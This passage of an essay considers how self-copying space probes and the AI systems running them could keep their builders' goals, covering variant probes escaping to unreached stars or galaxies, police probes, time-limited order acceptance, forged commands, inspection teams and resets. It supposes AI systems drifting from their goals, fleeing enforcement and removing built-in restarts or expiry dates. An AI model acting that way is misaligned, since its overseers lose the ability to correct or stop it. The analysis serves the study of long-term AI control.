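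A variant's copy takes 500 years to reach the next star, but a radio warning sent at its launch takes five. If faithful probes are already there, they have 495 years to prepare, and they may have a million machines to defend against one arrival. In settled regions, faithful probes should therefore be able to contain most variants that they detect early.

Faithful probes would have much more trouble stopping a variant that had time to build defences. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that if nobody can successfully attack occupied territory, existing civilisations can keep their values even after meeting aliens. The same defensive advantage would protect a variant that had taken over a star system. If attack is easier than defence, faithful probes can remove established variants, but the variants can also conquer faithful systems. In either case, it is best to stop a variant while it is still a single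 machine among many others.

A variant probe at the frontier can head for stars no probe has reached, so there are no faithful probes there to warn. Faithful probes can stop it only by reaching those stars first, which is hard if the variant copies itself faster.

Escape is even easier between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that, because space is expanding, a group that leaves fast enough for the edge of the reachable universe may be too far away to catch by the time anyone notices where it has gone. They calculate that probes launched at 80 percent of the speed of light could reach about 760 million galaxies, while probes launched at 99 percent could reach about 4.1 billion. If pursuers had only the slower ships, a group with the faster ones could escape to more than three billion galaxies that the pursuers couldn't reach. A group could also send so many ships in different directions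 that nobody could chase them all.

The surest way to prevent escapes is to reach every possible destination first. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation could send "police probes" to most of the universe, even if it had no other use for the territory. The probes could stay hidden and act only to stop unauthorised changes. Because they would need to be able to defeat any settlers they found, drift in their own goals would be especially dangerous, so each galaxy would need several probes to check one another.

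Shulman similarly argued that emulations would probably try to form a single coordinating authority before they dispersed in space, because coordination would become infeasible afterward.

### Fixed goals, later orders and rules for meeting

The builders also have to decide how much they or their successors should be able to change the probes' goals after launch. If the goals are fixed, no one can change them by sending forged commands, but any mistake in them is permanent.

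Shulman's 2012 reply to Hanson mentioned another option, in which probes carry an instruction to obey later orders that travel behind the frontier. The builders could then correct their mistakes, and the probes would not need to know the final goal when they left. However, someone else could send the orders. Signing them would protect the probes only until someone broke the signature scheme or stole the key. Even a genuine order could be harmful if the builders' civilisation had drifted while the probes stayed the same.

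A time limit on accepting orders would reduce these risks. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the builders made a serious mistake that they would notice within 1,000 years, and a one-in-100,000 chance each year that someone forges an order. If the probes accept orders for only the first 1,000 years, the risk of a forgery is about 1 percent, a tenth of the chance of a mistake worth correcting. If they accept orders for a million years, a forgery is almost certain.

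Corrections are also easiest to deliver in the early years. At Kowald's pace, the fleet is about 5 light-years from home after 1,000 years, so a radio message can reach every probe within about five years. After 100,000 years, the most distant probes would be 500 light-years away, and each would launch copies with the old goals while the message was on its way.

A third approach lets each branch of the fleet adapt, but gives all of them the same rule for settling differences when they meet. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes storing such rules perfectly from the start. This proposal assumes that the branches still share their goals but have developed different ways of pursuing them.

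For example, one branch might have learned to treat uploaded minds as people and another to treat them as recordings. The rule could require both to start fresh copies of the original AI, show them each side's evidence and accept the majority's verdict. A rule that let the larger branch win would be simpler, but it would favor whichever branch had copied itself faster and so strengthen the selection the builders wanted to prevent.

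Each branch would also have to check that the other was following the rule. In Shulman's 2010 paper, groups that distrust each other enforce treaties with joint inspection teams of copies from every side. The inspectors run inside a program whose code everyone can read, and each has an independent way to raise the alarm. They can send only short, public messages, which makes it hard to smuggle out secrets. Regular resets erase whatever else they have learned. Two branches could use similar teams to inspect each other's probes without revealing how to attack them.

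| Design | If the builders made a mistake | If someone forges an order | If two branches disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goals | It stays | The probes ignore it | They have no agreed way to settle it |
| Obeying later orders | The builders can correct it | It can replace the goals | The builders decide, if they still exist |
| A rule for meetings | It stays, unless the rule lets the judges reconsider it | The probes ignore it, but an impostor branch could influence the verdict | The rule decides, if both follow it |

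Builders could combine these designs by having the copies accept orders for the first 1,000 years, then fixing their goals permanently and leaving only the rule for meetings. Builders could not correct a mistake discovered after that. The rule for meetings also would not stop a variant that refused to follow it, so the fleet would still need local enforcement.

### Sending probes directly

The builders could reduce the need for enforcement by limiting the number of generations of copies. Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching probes from one place directly to every reachable galaxy, instead of in the short hops of Hanson's model. Flying to a more distant galaxy mostly just takes longer, and fixed launchers powered by the Sun would accelerate the probes.

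"Eternity in Six Hours" describes a scenario in which machines take Mercury apart over about 31 years to build a swarm of solar collectors. The swarm could collect enough energy to launch 30-gram replicators in at most six hours, but 500-tonne ones could take up to 11,400 years. When a probe arrived in a galaxy, it would build its own collectors and launch copies to nearly every star. At one extreme, only two steps of colonisation would separate the original civilisation from its most distant colonies.

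With only two generations of copying, selection has almost no effect during the expansion. A variant with a 1 percent advantage would increase by only about 2 percent relative to faithful copies. A line of descent is also less likely to change. If one copying in a million introduces an uncaught change, about 2 percent of lines change over 20,000 copyings, compared with one in 500,000 over two.

However, each first-generation probe would be the ancestor of all the machines in its galaxy. At the same error rate, about 4,100 of the 4.1 billion founding probes would be altered, and each could spread its altered goals to 100 billion star systems. The builders could inspect these probes at home, where they would have the best equipment, and send several to each galaxy to check one another on arrival.

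A majority vote among the probes that reach a galaxy would take more probes than Armstrong and Sandberg plan to send. Dust would destroy many of the fastest ones, and they calculate that only about one in 31 would reach the most distant galaxies. They allow 40 launches per galaxy to guarantee that one arrives, but if the losses are independent, there is a 27 percent chance that none arrives and only a 14 percent chance that at least three do, the minimum for a majority vote. About 260 launches would give a 99 percent chance of at least three arrivals. Sending that many to every galaxy would take the swarm about 15 hours.

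The plan may not be possible. Armstrong and Sandberg write that if there were ten times as many large dust particles, it would be difficult to get beyond our local group of galaxies. A civilisation could still reach nearer targets, but going further might require shorter hops and therefore more generations.

Launching all the probes at once also spreads any mistake in the original goals as widely as possible. The builders could still correct it if the probes listened for orders on the way. A radio message sent ten years after a probe left at 99 percent of the speed of light would catch up with it about 990 years later, which is early in a journey of billions of years. But a probe that listened for orders would be exposed to forged ones for as long as it listened.

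Even if lines of descent are short when the probes arrive, they grow longer as machines wear out and build replacements. The colonies would therefore need resets, supervision and inspection long after the expansion had ended.

### Could an institution really be this stable?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think there is a solid case that information could be preserved and that a dominant institution could protect itself. They are less sure that an institution could keep its AI systems faithful to its goals, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution there could stop all change if necessary. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

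Their argument assumes an institution with no serious military or economic rival. They recognise that it might have to prevent unauthorised space travel, since anyone who left its territory could build a rival civilisation. No institution has such dominance at the frontier of a scattered fleet, where the nearest faithful probes may be centuries away. The argument therefore applies better to a compact civilisation, or to one that has already occupied every place a rival could go.

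Formation Research, a group concerned about bad arrangements becoming permanent, responded on the online forum LessWrong. It accepts that digital systems could preserve their goals almost indefinitely, and regards this as a danger. North Korea's leaders have differed in personality and ability despite efforts to keep the regime the same, but a digital dictator would not change in this way. Formation Research suggests adding random noise to such a system's weights, restarting it regularly, or designing it to stop working after a time.

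Adding noise would be a poor remedy for machines that copy themselves, because it would create variants, and those that reproduced fastest could spread. Formation Research also concedes that noise would probably make a system less capable at everything, including the jobs people wanted it to do. A restart would interrupt the system's control and might give others a chance to remove it, but it could also restore the original goals more exactly. That is why *AGI and Lock-in* recommends resets as a way to keep goals stable. A system that can redesign itself might remove any restart or expiry date that its builders had included.

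A more fundamental criticism appears in *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, an online debate about whether anyone can keep advanced AI under control. One participant suggested that a well-aligned AI could design a successor with enough error correction to avoid corruption until the end of the universe. The reply was that this suggestion attributes a "magical quality" to error-correcting codes across different levels of a system.

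The criticism is right about codes, which protect only stored bits, but it does not rule out resets, fresh judges and supervisors, which all deal with behaviour. These safeguards may, however, share a flaw in reasoning. If a clever but mistaken argument convinces every copy of the original AI, a reset restores minds that the argument still convinces, and the judges vote for it unanimously. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that weak AI systems could learn to recognise troublesome arguments and keep others from seeing them, but someone has to identify the first example.

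Engineers can measure how often stored bits flip and calculate how much redundancy they need. Nobody has comparable figures for how often AI judges with different designs and training would make the same moral mistake. Showing that such mistakes occur in fewer than one in a million cases would take about three million cases without one, and researchers would have to know the right answer to every case.
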